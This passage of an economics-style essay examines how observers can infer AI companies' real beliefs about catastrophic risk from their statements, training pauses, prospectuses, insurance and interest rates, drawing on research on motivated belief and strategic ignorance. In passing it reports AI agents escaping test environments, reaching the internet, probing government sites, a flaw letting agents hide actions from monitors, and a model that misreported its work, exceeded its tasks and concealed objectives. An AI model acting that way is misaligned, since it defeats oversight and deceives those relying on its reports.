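Exxon rejects the accusation. Its spokesman Todd Spitler told Fortune that those who talk about how "Exxon Knew" are "wrong in their conclusions". He said the company's understanding had developed along with that of other scientists, and that its research had led to about 150 papers, more than 50 of them peer-reviewed. *Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s* notes that Exxon also won a court case in New York in 2019 over claims that it had misled people about climate change. Exxon has accused Oreskes of a conflict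 of interest. Scientific American's *Exxon's Own Models Predicted Global Warming* reports that a law firm suing oil companies paid her for 3.5 hours of consulting in 2017, and that the researchers say the firm played no part in the study.

The company's reply is partly right. Five of the 12 documents were published papers, so Exxon did not hide all of its projections, and no one in 1982 could have known how accurate they would turn out to be. But this doesn't explain why the company's leaders dismissed climate models in general when their own models consistently showed warming. Scientific American notes that none of the projections allowed for a future without warming.

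The study is better evidence of what the company knew than of what Raymond believed. One of the 1982 projections appeared in a confidential briefing that circulated widely among Exxon's managers, so they had access to it but may not have accepted it. Ed Garvey, who worked on climate science at Exxon in the late 1970s, told Scientific American that the scientists did good work and the board was "not listening". The board may have been careless, or it may have preferred not to believe its scientists, and neither is quite the same as lying. The evidence of a gap between the company's research and its public statements is strong whichever explanation is true.

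### Accusations in the AI industry

People on both sides of the dispute over AI have accused the other side of saying things they don't believe. In October 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, wrote in his essay *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. According to eWeek's *White House and Anthropic Clash Over AI Regulation*, he also argued that many people are "pretending that AI cannot threaten humanity".

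David Sacks, the venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI, responded by accusing Anthropic of strategic pessimism. He wrote on X that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also said it was principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. The *Global Times* later made a similar accusation about Amodei's plan for slower development.

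Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Amodei also rebutted Sacks's claims, and the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

Sacks claimed in his post that Anthropic's lobbying led states to adopt rules that damage start-ups, and that the company stirs up fear as part of a plan to benefit from those rules. These claims need different evidence. The first could be true even if everyone at Anthropic sincerely expected a catastrophe, and Sacks offered no evidence of what its leaders privately believe.

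He did identify a possible motive. Anthropic is a large developer, and rules with a high fixed cost would hurt smaller competitors more. Some critics add that warnings are a kind of advertising, because a product that might threaten humanity must be powerful. But having a motive doesn't prove that a warning is insincere. The warnings also hurt Anthropic. A column by Lee (2025) is headlined *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*. The company may not have expected so hostile a reaction, however.

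Clark's accusation has the same weakness. Companies that state a low estimate save money on safety work and face fewer demands for regulation, so they have a motive as well. But many of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed also give very low figures, and most of them have no AI laboratory to protect, so an executive who gives a low figure may well believe it.

To prove insincerity, an accuser would need a dated internal estimate that differs from the public one and evidence that the speaker knew about it, as with the Exxon documents. The two estimates would also have to concern the same event, period and conditions. A company does not contradict itself by telling customers that its current chatbot is safe and telling legislators that AI could cause a catastrophe within ten years.

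AI companies' internal risk assessments, emails and board papers could provide such evidence, particularly if a court ordered their release. A frank email from one employee would not be enough, because people inside a company disagree about the risk as much as outsiders do. Legislators can examine the claim about start-ups without these documents by asking what a proposed rule would cost companies of different sizes. They can then exempt the smallest if the cost is out of proportion to the danger their systems pose.

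## What conduct reveals about risk beliefs

Internal documents like Exxon's rarely become public, so observers usually judge an actor's beliefs by what it does. For example, a developer seems to take the danger more seriously if it delays a valuable product than if it releases everything quickly. The belief inferred this way is the actor's revealed belief. It is hard to infer because conduct also depends on things that outsiders often can't see.

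### One contribution, many possible estimates

In the example of A and B, an actor that contributes stops adding effort when:

estimate × loss = cost of a unit of effort × e^G

G is everyone's total effort. An observer who knows the cost and the total effort can work out the product of an actor's risk estimate and its loss, but not either figure separately. The actors in the table all contribute 2.08, although their estimates range from 2% to about 22%.

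| Risk estimate | Loss in a catastrophe | Cost of a unit of effort | Others' effort | Own effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 100 | 1 | 0 | 2.08 |
| 2% | 400 | 1 | 0 | 2.08 |
| 4% | 100 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.08 |
| 21.7% | 100 | 1 | 1 | 2.08 |

One actor might be a company that counts only its shareholders' losses, and another a government that counts its whole population's. A third might be able to hire experienced evaluators cheaply, and a fourth might leave part of the safety work to others.

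An actor that does nothing reveals even less about its beliefs. B contributed nothing because A had already done more than B wanted. An observer who knew the costs could conclude only that B valued removing the risk at no more than 8, A's valuation. If B would lose 100 in a catastrophe, its estimate of the risk could be anything from 0 to 8%.

B would reveal more about its risk estimate if A went bankrupt and stopped contributing. B would then provide 0.69 if its estimate were 2% and 1.95 if it were 7%, but still nothing if it were 1% or lower.

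A quick release is ambiguous too, since Tan's saviour premium can make a worried developer launch as early as an unworried one.

### Costly signals

The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 how people's actions can be credible evidence of something when their word alone would not be. In his main example, employers can't see which applicants are able. If able people find education easier than others do, some level of education is worth the trouble only for them. Employers can then treat a degree as evidence of ability, even if the courses teach nothing useful.

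An act can similarly reveal a risk belief if it would be too expensive for someone who didn't hold that belief. Suppose that a catastrophe would cost a company $1 trillion and that delaying its next product would remove a tenth of the risk. If the company puts the risk at 10%, the delay is worth $10 billion to it. If it puts the risk at 2%, the delay is worth $2 billion. A company that accepts a delay costing $5 billion therefore shows that it puts the risk at 5% or more.

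Cheap safety measures don't distinguish the two companies. If outside evaluators cost $50 million and remove 1% of the risk, they are worth $200 million even to a company that puts the risk at 2%, so both companies would admit them.

Side benefits also weaken the signal. If customers and regulators reward a company that delays, and their goodwill is worth $4 billion, the less worried company gains $6 billion in total from the delay, so it too accepts the $5 billion cost. The worried company, which would pay up to $14 billion, could then set itself apart only by accepting a delay that cost more than $6 billion.

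### A likelihood ratio for a training pause

To measure how strongly an act suggests that a company is worried about catastrophic risk, an observer can divide the probability that a worried company would do it by the probability that an unworried one would. The result is called the likelihood ratio.

Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be worried or unworried about a catastrophe. The company's AI agents then break out of a test environment, and it pauses training to repair the fault. The observer thinks 90% of worried companies would pause, and 60% of unworried ones would too, since no company wants its software to attack outsiders. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so the observer's confidence that the company is worried rises only from 50% to 60%.

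| Act | Chance if worried | Chance if unworried | Confidence that it is worried if it acts | Confidence if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing after a break-out | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Pausing with no incident | 30% | 5% | 86% | 42% |

These probabilities are invented, but the pattern is general. When most companies would pause, continuing reveals more about a company's beliefs than pausing does. A pause without a prior incident would be stronger evidence of concern, even though most worried companies wouldn't pause then either.

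Repeated acts count as separate evidence only if they have separate causes. Three independent pauses, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would raise the observer's confidence from 50% to 77%. But if all three responded to the same security fault, they might provide little more evidence than a single pause.

### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI paused training twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the first, a two-week halt to reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models intended for release. The company said it did this because of the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its unreleased model Astra might be capable of severe cyberattacks. It held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

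Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns. The rarity of the decision is limited evidence of the company's beliefs about risk, because no leading developer is known to have faced quite the same situation before. Even an unworried company would have had good reason to do the same, since a second attack like the one on Hugging Face could have brought lawsuits and new regulation.

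The cost of the pause is also unclear. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that work on customer-facing products continued. It also cites outside experts who thought the computing power used to investigate the attack probably cost $4 million to $15 million. Even $15 million is only about 0.001% of the $1.25 trillion valuation at which OpenAI was raising money in November. The lost research time presumably cost much more.

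OpenAI's new routines are better evidence of its beliefs about risk than the pause because they are a continuing expense. OpenAI now monitors training runs and evaluations in which its most capable models use tools, which it estimates adds roughly 20% to the computing power those models use. Staff are expected to stop the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. OpenAI also accepts that its safeguards for Astra will sometimes interrupt customers' legitimate work. But the monitoring also protects OpenAI's own data and systems, so the company would want some of it even if it expected no catastrophe.

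The second pause began in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that OpenAI made the decision hours after disclosing, on 25 September, that it was reviewing its agents' unexpected behaviour on federal websites. The timing suggests OpenAI was reacting to bad publicity.

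OpenAI's own dates suggest that the public reaction to the disclosure didn't cause the pause, although OpenAI may have expected that reaction. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The pause would then have started around 20 September, five days before the disclosure.

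Security is a more convincing explanation. Before resuming frontier training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its research environments. The agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the faults they had used and cut off internet access. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

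Any competent company would have stopped to close holes like these, so observers can infer little from the pause about whether OpenAI's leaders put the chance of a global catastrophe at 1% or 20%.

OpenAI was also considering a share sale, and announced in June that it had filed confidentially for one (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). A company considering a share sale wants to show investors rapid growth, so pausing is a greater sacrifice and therefore stronger evidence that it is worried about risk. But it also wants to avoid another scandal, which gives even an unworried company a reason to pause. Outsiders can't tell which consideration mattered more.

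### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). In some tests the model did not accurately report what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off".

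The cancellation is better evidence of concern than the pauses, because OpenAI gave up a finished product shortly before its developer conference, where it has often presented new products. OpenAI also gave its main rival, Anthropic, an opportunity. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi judged that Anthropic clearly had the best model available and would keep that lead at least until OpenAI's next release. An unworried company would have been tempted to release the model with a warning.

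There is a commercial explanation, however. Businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, so the model was a flawed product as well as a possible danger. The delay was also short. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, at most about seven weeks after customers would have received the cancelled model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that this was days before Anthropic's stock market debut and that OpenAI has postponed its own listing until next year.

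The episode therefore shows that OpenAI will give up some revenue over a model's behaviour. But the faults the company found would have mattered to customers anyway, so we can't infer from the episode how likely it thinks human extinction is.

### Anthropic's weakened pledge

Anthropic also paused some of its training environments in August, and the same explanations apply. It wanted to prevent security failures, and on 1 June it had announced a confidential filing for a prospective share sale (Anthropic, 2026).

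Anthropic's change of policy in February is harder to interpret. The company had promised to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Axios reports that it rolled back this promise in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it publishes for developing more capable models. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while less careful rivals carried on, the world could become less safe.

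Anthropic's other statements don't fit with a drop in its risk estimate, which an observer might otherwise infer. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, and in September he called for slower development across the industry.

Anthropic more likely lost confidence that its rivals would hold back. Like the countries in Roussel and colleagues' model that pause only if they trust their rival to do the same, it could drop an unconditional pledge without changing its estimate of the risk.

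Promising to pause requires almost no sacrifice while a company's models are far from the limit, but a large one as they approach it. A company that withdraws its promise at that point may be as worried as before but unwilling to make the sacrifice. If so, the original promise revealed little about its beliefs, because an unworried company could have made it just as easily.

On the day of the listing, Amodei made a new promise that Anthropic would pace its training and releases, "taking as long as is necessary", and would not bend to business or political pressure (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). The prospectus fits badly with this promise. As thezvi reads it, Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators unilaterally but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

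Two facts will make it easier to judge whether Anthropic means what it says. The founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so they couldn't easily blame outside shareholders for breaking the promise. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the company has also committed to spending about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. A long pause would leave much of that capacity idle, so pausing anyway would be strong evidence that Anthropic was worried. Carrying on would be weaker evidence that it wasn't, because the cost might deter a worried company too.

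The White House accord of 29 September is weak evidence of what the companies that signed it believe about AI risk. It is voluntary, so an unworried company could sign and later do very little, and publicly refusing a president's invitation might have harmed any company. Outsiders will learn more from what the companies do under the accord, such as whether they let outside reviewers publish unfavourable findings.

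### What Anthropic told its investors

On 26 October, Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must file before first selling shares to the public. In it, the company warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and says that people inside the organisation share this concern.

The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing is unusually long. It takes up 93 of 335 pages, while SpaceX's took up 38 of more than 250, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A chart in Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, gives its length as 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's.

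The length of a risk disclosure is a poor measure of how worried a company is, though. Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, filed 50,400 words even though its products could not plausibly end humanity. Investors can sue a company that leaves out an important risk, so lawyers prefer to include too much. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Anthropic could hardly have left out extinction after its chief executive had publicly estimated its probability.

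Observers learn more from the specific admissions than from the general warning. Anthropic says that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". Few lawyers would include this in a standard list of risks. Publishing it shows that Anthropic knows about the problem and can't later plead ignorance.

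Liability gives Anthropic reasons both to disclose risks and to keep quiet, because a warning protects it against lawsuits from disappointed shareholders but could help other plaintiffs. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, mentions a suit in which advocacy groups allege that Anthropic and other developers knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. If Anthropic had been thinking only of that suit, it would have said as little as possible.

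The prospectus is also some evidence against David Sacks's accusation that Anthropic spreads fear to win favourable regulation. If the company were exaggerating the danger to sway regulators, it would have had reason to reassure investors, who could have been put off by talk of extinction. Instead, it repeated the warning to them in a document where false statements can lead to lawsuits.

thezvi thinks that Anthropic did soften the message. He notes that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most problems of alignment as ordinary technical ones, and he concludes that the company plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. A company selling shares has an obvious motive to do that. Since the prospectus gives no probability, neither reading yields an estimate.

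### Insurance terms

An insurer stakes its own money on its view of a risk, so its prices should reflect that view. If it charges $20 million a year to insure against a $1 billion loss, it presumably thinks the chance of a claim is below 2% a year, since the premium also has to cover its expenses.

But the price of such a policy reflects only disasters that the insurer and its customer would both survive. Nobody could claim after an extinction, so an insurer loses nothing by leaving the risk of extinction out of the price.

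An insurer's refusal to cover a risk reveals even less about how likely it thinks the risk is. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry may lack the "capacity or expertise" to cover a catastrophic AI incident. An insurer with $50 billion can't promise to pay $1 trillion, whether it thinks the chance of having to do so is 10% or one in a million. Insurers also have almost no past claims of this kind to base a price on. Anthropic's difficulty in finding cover is good evidence that the possible loss is enormous and uncertain, but it isn't evidence of whether insurers share Amodei's estimate.

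### Share prices and interest rates

The warnings did not deter investors. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, and they closed at just over $97 on their first day of trading, 19 November (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

Buying shares doesn't show that investors dismiss the danger from AI. Suppose an investor expects a share to be worth $120 in a year if humanity survives, while the same money in a bond would become $105. If AI kills everyone first, both are worthless. The share is the better purchase whether she puts the chance of extinction at 1% or 25%, because the risk reduces the expected value of both by the same proportion. thezvi makes the same point about Anthropic's own shares and bonds.

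Share prices respond to smaller disasters that would ruin a company but leave its investors alive. Anthropic tells investors that a serious accident at any leading developer could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation. If Anthropic's shares fell after such an accident, investors might be expecting stricter rules rather than a higher chance of catastrophe.

Interest rates avoid part of this problem because they reflect how people value the future as a whole. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish explain the connection in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*. People who expect to die soon have less reason to save, so lenders demand a higher return. People who expect to be much richer soon also have less reason to save. In simplified form:

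real interest rate = impatience + yearly chance of extinction + θ × expected growth

Here θ measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption to waiting for a richer future. If investors put the chance of extinction at 10%, spread evenly over the next 20 years, real interest rates would be about half a percentage point higher than if they expected no risk. At 25%, rates would be about 1.4 points higher.

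In 2023 three economists argued that long-term real interest rates were too low for investors to be expecting either extinction or explosive growth from AI within about 30 years. Those rates were evidence about the beliefs of people with a great deal of money at stake. A rise in rates since then would be harder to interpret, because both optimism about growth and fear of extinction push rates up.

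Other influences on interest rates can also outweigh the effect of beliefs about extinction. Real yields on ten-year American government bonds rose by more than three percentage points between 2021 and 2023, largely because the Federal Reserve was fighting inflation. An investor who expects extinction can profit only by borrowing now and spending the money before it happens. Few people can borrow enough to move the market, so prices may not fully reflect worried investors' beliefs.

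### Safety budgets, departing staff and government institutes

Safety spending is hard to compare between companies, although it seems the most direct measure of their concern. OpenAI's 20% refers only to the computing power that it monitors, not to its whole budget, and the company says the cost varies greatly between tasks. A company could also count ordinary security, customer support or legal work as safety. Even a well-defined figure would depend on the cost of safety work as well as the company's estimate of the risk, so a developer that found a cheaper way to test its models might spend less and be safer.

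Safety staff numbers have the same weakness, and they also depend on how many qualified people a company can hire. Comparisons would be more useful if companies reported the same categories every year. If a company then suddenly cut its safety staff without changing its methods, the cut would be hard to explain except by lower concern or greater haste.

Employees who resign over safety reveal their own beliefs, not the company's. Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic shows that at least one insider thought the danger serious enough to leave. A resignation is stronger evidence of such a belief if the employee gives up shares shortly before a $2 trillion listing than if they have another well-paid job waiting.

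People who stay may be as worried as those who leave. Marcus Williams, who gave the 70% estimate, works at OpenAI. An employee with an estimate that high may stay to work on prevention, and others may stay for the money. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, so a handful of resignations can't show what the typical employee thinks.

Governments reveal something about their beliefs when they fund institutes to test AI systems. Suppose a government pays $100 million a year for one and expects it to remove a thousandth of the risk of a catastrophe that would cost the country $10 trillion. If preventing that catastrophe were its only motive, its estimate of the risk would have to be at least 1% to justify the spending.

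Fear of extinction is seldom a government's only motive for funding AI safety. A government that dismisses the risk might spend as much to protect banks and power stations from AI-assisted hackers, or to attract AI companies. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025 and emphasised crime and national security, so the institute's budget is a poor guide to what ministers think about extinction.

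A small budget is ambiguous too. A government may spend little because it doubts the danger, or because it expects to rely on the American and British institutes, as B relied on A. An observer could tell which only by seeing what the government did if those institutes closed.

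## Beliefs that suit the believer and the choice not to find out

An observer who correctly inferred an actor's risk estimate would still not know how the actor reached it. An executive may put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% because the evidence persuaded her, or because a higher figure would mean giving up a product she has worked on for years. In the second case she has a motivated belief, one she holds sincerely but that her own interests helped to shape.

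She would write the same figure in her diary, so she isn't lying, but she hasn't made an honest mistake either. Someone who misreads a test result by accident would be just as likely to misread it if their bonus depended on the opposite answer, whereas she would probably have reached a higher figure if her job had been to inspect the product.

Motivated beliefs let an actor leave safety work to others without feeling guilty. Penalties for dishonesty don't apply to such an actor, because it isn't being dishonest. Evidence of danger also does less to correct a motivated belief than to correct an honest mistake, because the actor has a reason to explain the evidence away.

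### Why people value certain beliefs

In standard economics, more information never hurts, because a person can always ignore it. Bénabou and Tirole (2016) argue in *Mindful Economics* that people also value some beliefs for their own sake and trade accuracy against comfort or usefulness, usually without noticing.

Some beliefs appeal to people because they feel good, and others because they are useful. People enjoy thinking that they are clever and decent, or that the future looks bright, and they suffer while they expect a disaster. Confidence helps people persist with long projects, and a person who is convinced of her own honesty finds it easier to convince others. An executive who sincerely thinks her product is safe will probably sell it better than one who is pretending. The harm comes later, when she acts on the belief and it is wrong.

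Bénabou and Tirole describe three ways people protect such beliefs. People may avoid information, as when those at risk of Huntington's disease refuse a free and accurate test. They may play down bad news. Or they may do something they can later treat as evidence, as when a sick person takes on strenuous tasks to prove that nothing is wrong. An AI laboratory could similarly skip a dangerous-capability test, run it and dismiss the result, or treat its own safety pledges as proof that it is more careful than its rivals.

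They also list three signs that a mistaken belief is motivated:

- The error follows the person's interest. Most people read ambiguous feedback about themselves favourably, but an athlete who needs a reason to train may put past wins down to luck.
- Intelligence gives no protection. In studies by Dan Kahan and colleagues, people who did best on tests of reasoning made fewer self-serving errors on neutral questions but more on politically charged ones, such as climate change and gun control.
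- A challenge provokes anger. Someone who was merely confused would welcome more data.

Technically skilled laboratory leaders can therefore still hold motivated beliefs, and their skill may even make them better at finding reasons to dismiss a warning. Anger in politics, however, is weak evidence that a belief is motivated. David Sacks replied sharply to Jack Clark's essay, but Clark had suggested that many people were pretending, and an honest sceptic would resent that too.

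The best evidence for the theory comes from experiments that measure how people revise their beliefs. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) describes two in which researchers gave participants feedback on how their IQ ranked against other people's and rewarded accurate guesses about their own rank. People revised their guesses too little after bad news and much more accurately after good news. Some paid to avoid learning their exact score. When the researchers assigned the ranks at random, so that they did not depend on IQ, the bias disappeared.

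### How denial spreads through a group

In his paper, Bénabou examines when one person's denial makes another's more likely. He assumes that everyone in a group sees the same news, so nobody is copying a better-informed colleague. He finds that the effect depends on whether a person gains or loses when others ignore the news.

In the model, each member of a group decides whether to push ahead with a joint project. The result for each member is:

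value of the project × (α × own effort + (1 − α) × average effort of the others)

Here α is the share of the result that depends on a member's own effort. While they wait for the result, members also feel hope or dread in proportion to what they expect. When bad news comes, each member can accept it and stop work, or put it out of mind and carry on.

Suppose the project has a 90% chance of being sound. If everyone pushes ahead, each member gains 10 from a sound project and loses 10 from a flawed one. Effort reduces a member's payoff by 1, α is 0.2, and the feeling during the wait is worth a quarter of the result a member expects. The table shows one member's total payoff after news arrives that the project is flawed.

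| The member's response | If the others accept the news | If the others are in denial |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts it | 0 | −8 in losses and −2 in dread: −10 |
| Denies it | −1 in effort, −2 in losses, +2.5 in hope: −0.5 | −1 in effort, −10 in losses, +2 in hope: −9 |

If the others accept the news, they stop, and the member does best to stop too. If the others carry on, she will lose 8 whatever she does. Accepting the news would then make her dread that loss, so she prefers to deny the news. Her hope is worth slightly less in a group that is used to denial, because she knows she tends to forget bad news and allows for this. Either shared acceptance or shared denial can last, but the members end up far worse off in denial.

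Someone with the same feelings who worked alone would accept the news. Her effort alone would determine the result, so she would lose 11 by denying the news and gain only 2.5 in hope.

Bénabou calls this the "Mutually Assured Delusion" principle. For some strength of feeling, realism and denial are both stable if:

chance of bad news × difference between the good and bad results < others' share of the result × loss if the project is flawed

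In the example, the left side is 0.1 × 20 = 2 and the right side is 0.8 × 10 = 8. Both states can last if the feeling is worth between about 19% and 30% of the expected result. Below 19% the group always accepts the news, and above 30% it can't remain fully realistic.

The contagion reverses when other people's optimism does good. If a football striker ignores the odds against winning and keeps running, his teammates have a better chance of winning and so have less need to deceive themselves.

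In the voluntary-contribution model, a worried actor does more because a sceptic does less, but in Bénabou's model the worried actor may stop worrying because the sceptic's recklessness makes the truth harder to bear. An engineer who is sure that rival laboratories will press on has a similar reason to decide that the danger isn't real.

Bénabou expects collective denial most often in ventures that combine new, complex technology with good profits and a small chance of disaster, and among people who can't easily leave. AI development fits this description unusually well, since nobody can leave a world in which a catastrophe happens. He adds that subordinates tend to take their beliefs from their leaders, whose decisions affect them more than the reverse. Worse news may shock a group out of its delusion, but it may also drive a realistic group into one if its members' fortunes are closely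 tied.

For the same reason, organisations benefit from protecting dissenters before any bad news arrives, for instance with rules for whistle-blowers. Once it has arrived, everyone may prefer to silence the person who brought it.

The real-world evidence for the model is suggestive. Bénabou cites a study of the American housing bubble by Cheng and colleagues, which found that managers who packaged mortgages for investors were more likely than lawyers or financial analysts outside the business to buy a house at the peak, and slower to sell. People who were only pretending to believe in rising prices would have protected their own savings. At the investment bank Bear Stearns, employees held 30% of the shares until the last day. But these cases don't show that the managers' feelings caused their optimism, and Bénabou acknowledged in 2013 that nobody had formally studied motivated thinking across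 a whole firm or market.

A person's own savings are also a weaker test of their beliefs about AI risk because, like share prices, they can reflect fear of an accident that would ruin a company but not fear of extinction.

### Self-serving judgements in bargaining

People choose to work for AI laboratories, so their beliefs may have differed from outsiders' before they were hired. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and their colleagues avoided this problem by assigning people to sides at random.

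In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) review their experiments, in which two people read the same file about a collision between a motorcycle and a car. One acted as the injured plaintiff, who was suing for $100,000, and the other as the defendant. Both then guessed what a real judge had awarded from the same file. In the early experiments, plaintiffs' guesses were on average almost twice as high as defendants'. Babcock and Loewenstein conclude that this self-serving bias causes negotiations to fail and that it comes from selective evaluation of the information. They also found it in negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

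Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, tested a remedy on 49 pairs of MBA students. Before negotiating, students in about half the pairs had to list the weaknesses in their own case. Each pair then had 30 minutes to settle, and each side paid $5,000 in imaginary legal fees for every five minutes without a deal. If they failed, the plaintiff got the judge's award of $30,560. The researchers rewarded accurate guesses about the award with money or course credit, and the bargaining result counted towards the students' grades.

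| | No list | Listed own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that settled | 65% | 96% |
| Average gap between plaintiff's and defendant's guesses | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Average legal fees | $27,308 | $13,478 |

The reward for accuracy did not remove the bias, so the students were probably not just talking up their side. With the list, the remaining gap was too small to distinguish from zero. In an earlier experiment, warning participants that people tend to be biased had not reduced the bias. They expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

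An AI executive, with years of work and a fortune at stake, has more reason for bias than students who spent half an hour on a fictional injury case. Babcock and colleagues point to studies in which experienced lawyers and union negotiators showed similar biases, so expertise may not help much. The cause could still be attention rather than desire, since a person preparing one side of a case naturally thinks about its strengths. But in other experiments that Bénabou cites, people's predictions leaned towards the outcomes that would pay them, even though they had no case to prepare and were also paid for accuracy.

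These results suggest an inexpensive measure for laboratories. Before releasing a system, they could require the team that built it to write down the strongest reasons to think it unsafe. Telling the team that developers tend to be overconfident would probably do little.

### Choosing not to know

Strategic ignorance means avoiding information because having it would create a reason or a duty to act. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang devised the standard experiment on it in 2007. In the basic version, one person, the "dictator", chose between an option that gave them $6 and a stranger $1 and an option that gave both $5. About three quarters chose the equal split.

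In another version, the dictators knew their own payments but not the stranger's. The $6 option was equally likely to give the stranger $1 or $5, and the $5 option gave the stranger the other amount. Dictators could click to find out which, for free, but more than 40% didn't. When the $6 option gave the stranger only $1, fewer than four in ten dictators now chose the fair $5 option.

Larson and Capra's *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2009) repeated the experiment under double-blind conditions, with controls for other explanations, and confirmed the finding. The order in which dictators see the payments may also matter. In the original design, they saw their own payment before deciding whether to look at the stranger's, and *First Show Me the Money* (2017) tested a version that reversed this.

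*Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 56 treatment effects from experiments of this type, covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. On average, 40% of participants avoided easily available information about how their choice would affect someone else. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could avoid this information than when the researchers provided it.

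Vu and colleagues found evidence that people were looking for an excuse to be selfish while still thinking well of themselves. This fits the behavior of the dictators in Dana's experiment, many of whom would have shared if they had known the facts but preferred not to know them. But some participants may just have been lazy or incurious, so not all of the 40% were necessarily making excuses.

An AI developer that doesn't test for a dangerous capability is in a similar position, because a bad result would oblige it to delay a product. But a company's test can cost millions, so skipping it is less suspicious than failing to click a button. Companies, unlike dictators in a laboratory experiment, also face questions from lawyers, regulators and journalists.

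### When ignorance makes other countries pay

A government can gain from ignorance even if it has no wish to feel good about itself. *Strategic information acquisition and the mitigation of global warming* (Morath, 2010) shows that a country may prefer not to learn how much it would benefit from climate protection, even when the information is free.

In Morath's 2008 working paper, two countries share a danger and decide how much to spend on reducing it. Neither knows how much it would benefit from the reduction, only how likely each possible value is. Each country first decides whether to find out its own value, and anything it learns becomes public. Both then choose their contributions, and the country that values protection more provides all of it.

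The earlier example of A and B, with a constant cost of effort, can show how this works. Removing the risk is still worth 8 to A, but B doesn't know its own valuation, which is equally likely to be 2 or 10.

| | B doesn't find out | B finds out that its valuation is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | A, because B expects its valuation to be 6 | B, because 10 is more than 8 |
| Total effort | ln 8, or 2.08 | ln 10, or 2.30 |
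| Risk left | 12.5% | 10% |
| B's spending plus expected loss | 1.25 | 3.30 |

If the valuation turns out to be 2, A pays in either case and nothing changes. A study can therefore only hurt B, by about 1.03 on average, so B is better off without one. The two countries together, however, would be better off if B learned that the valuation was high.

Finding out also has an advantage, because B could then choose the level of protection that suits it. In this example the advantage outweighs the bill only if B's high valuation is more than about 37. B would want to know, for instance, if its valuation had a 10% chance of being 50 and a 90% chance of being 2. A country that fears it may be exceptionally exposed therefore has good reason to investigate. Strategic ignorance is tempting mainly for countries that would turn out to be somewhat more exposed than the country now paying.

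Morath shows that a country that expects to contribute to a public good anyway always gains from studying how much it values that good, if the other country stays uninformed. If the valuation turns out to be low, the other country contributes instead, and if it turns out to be high, the first country knows to contribute more. When both countries can investigate, the one whose valuation could turn out highest stays uninformed.

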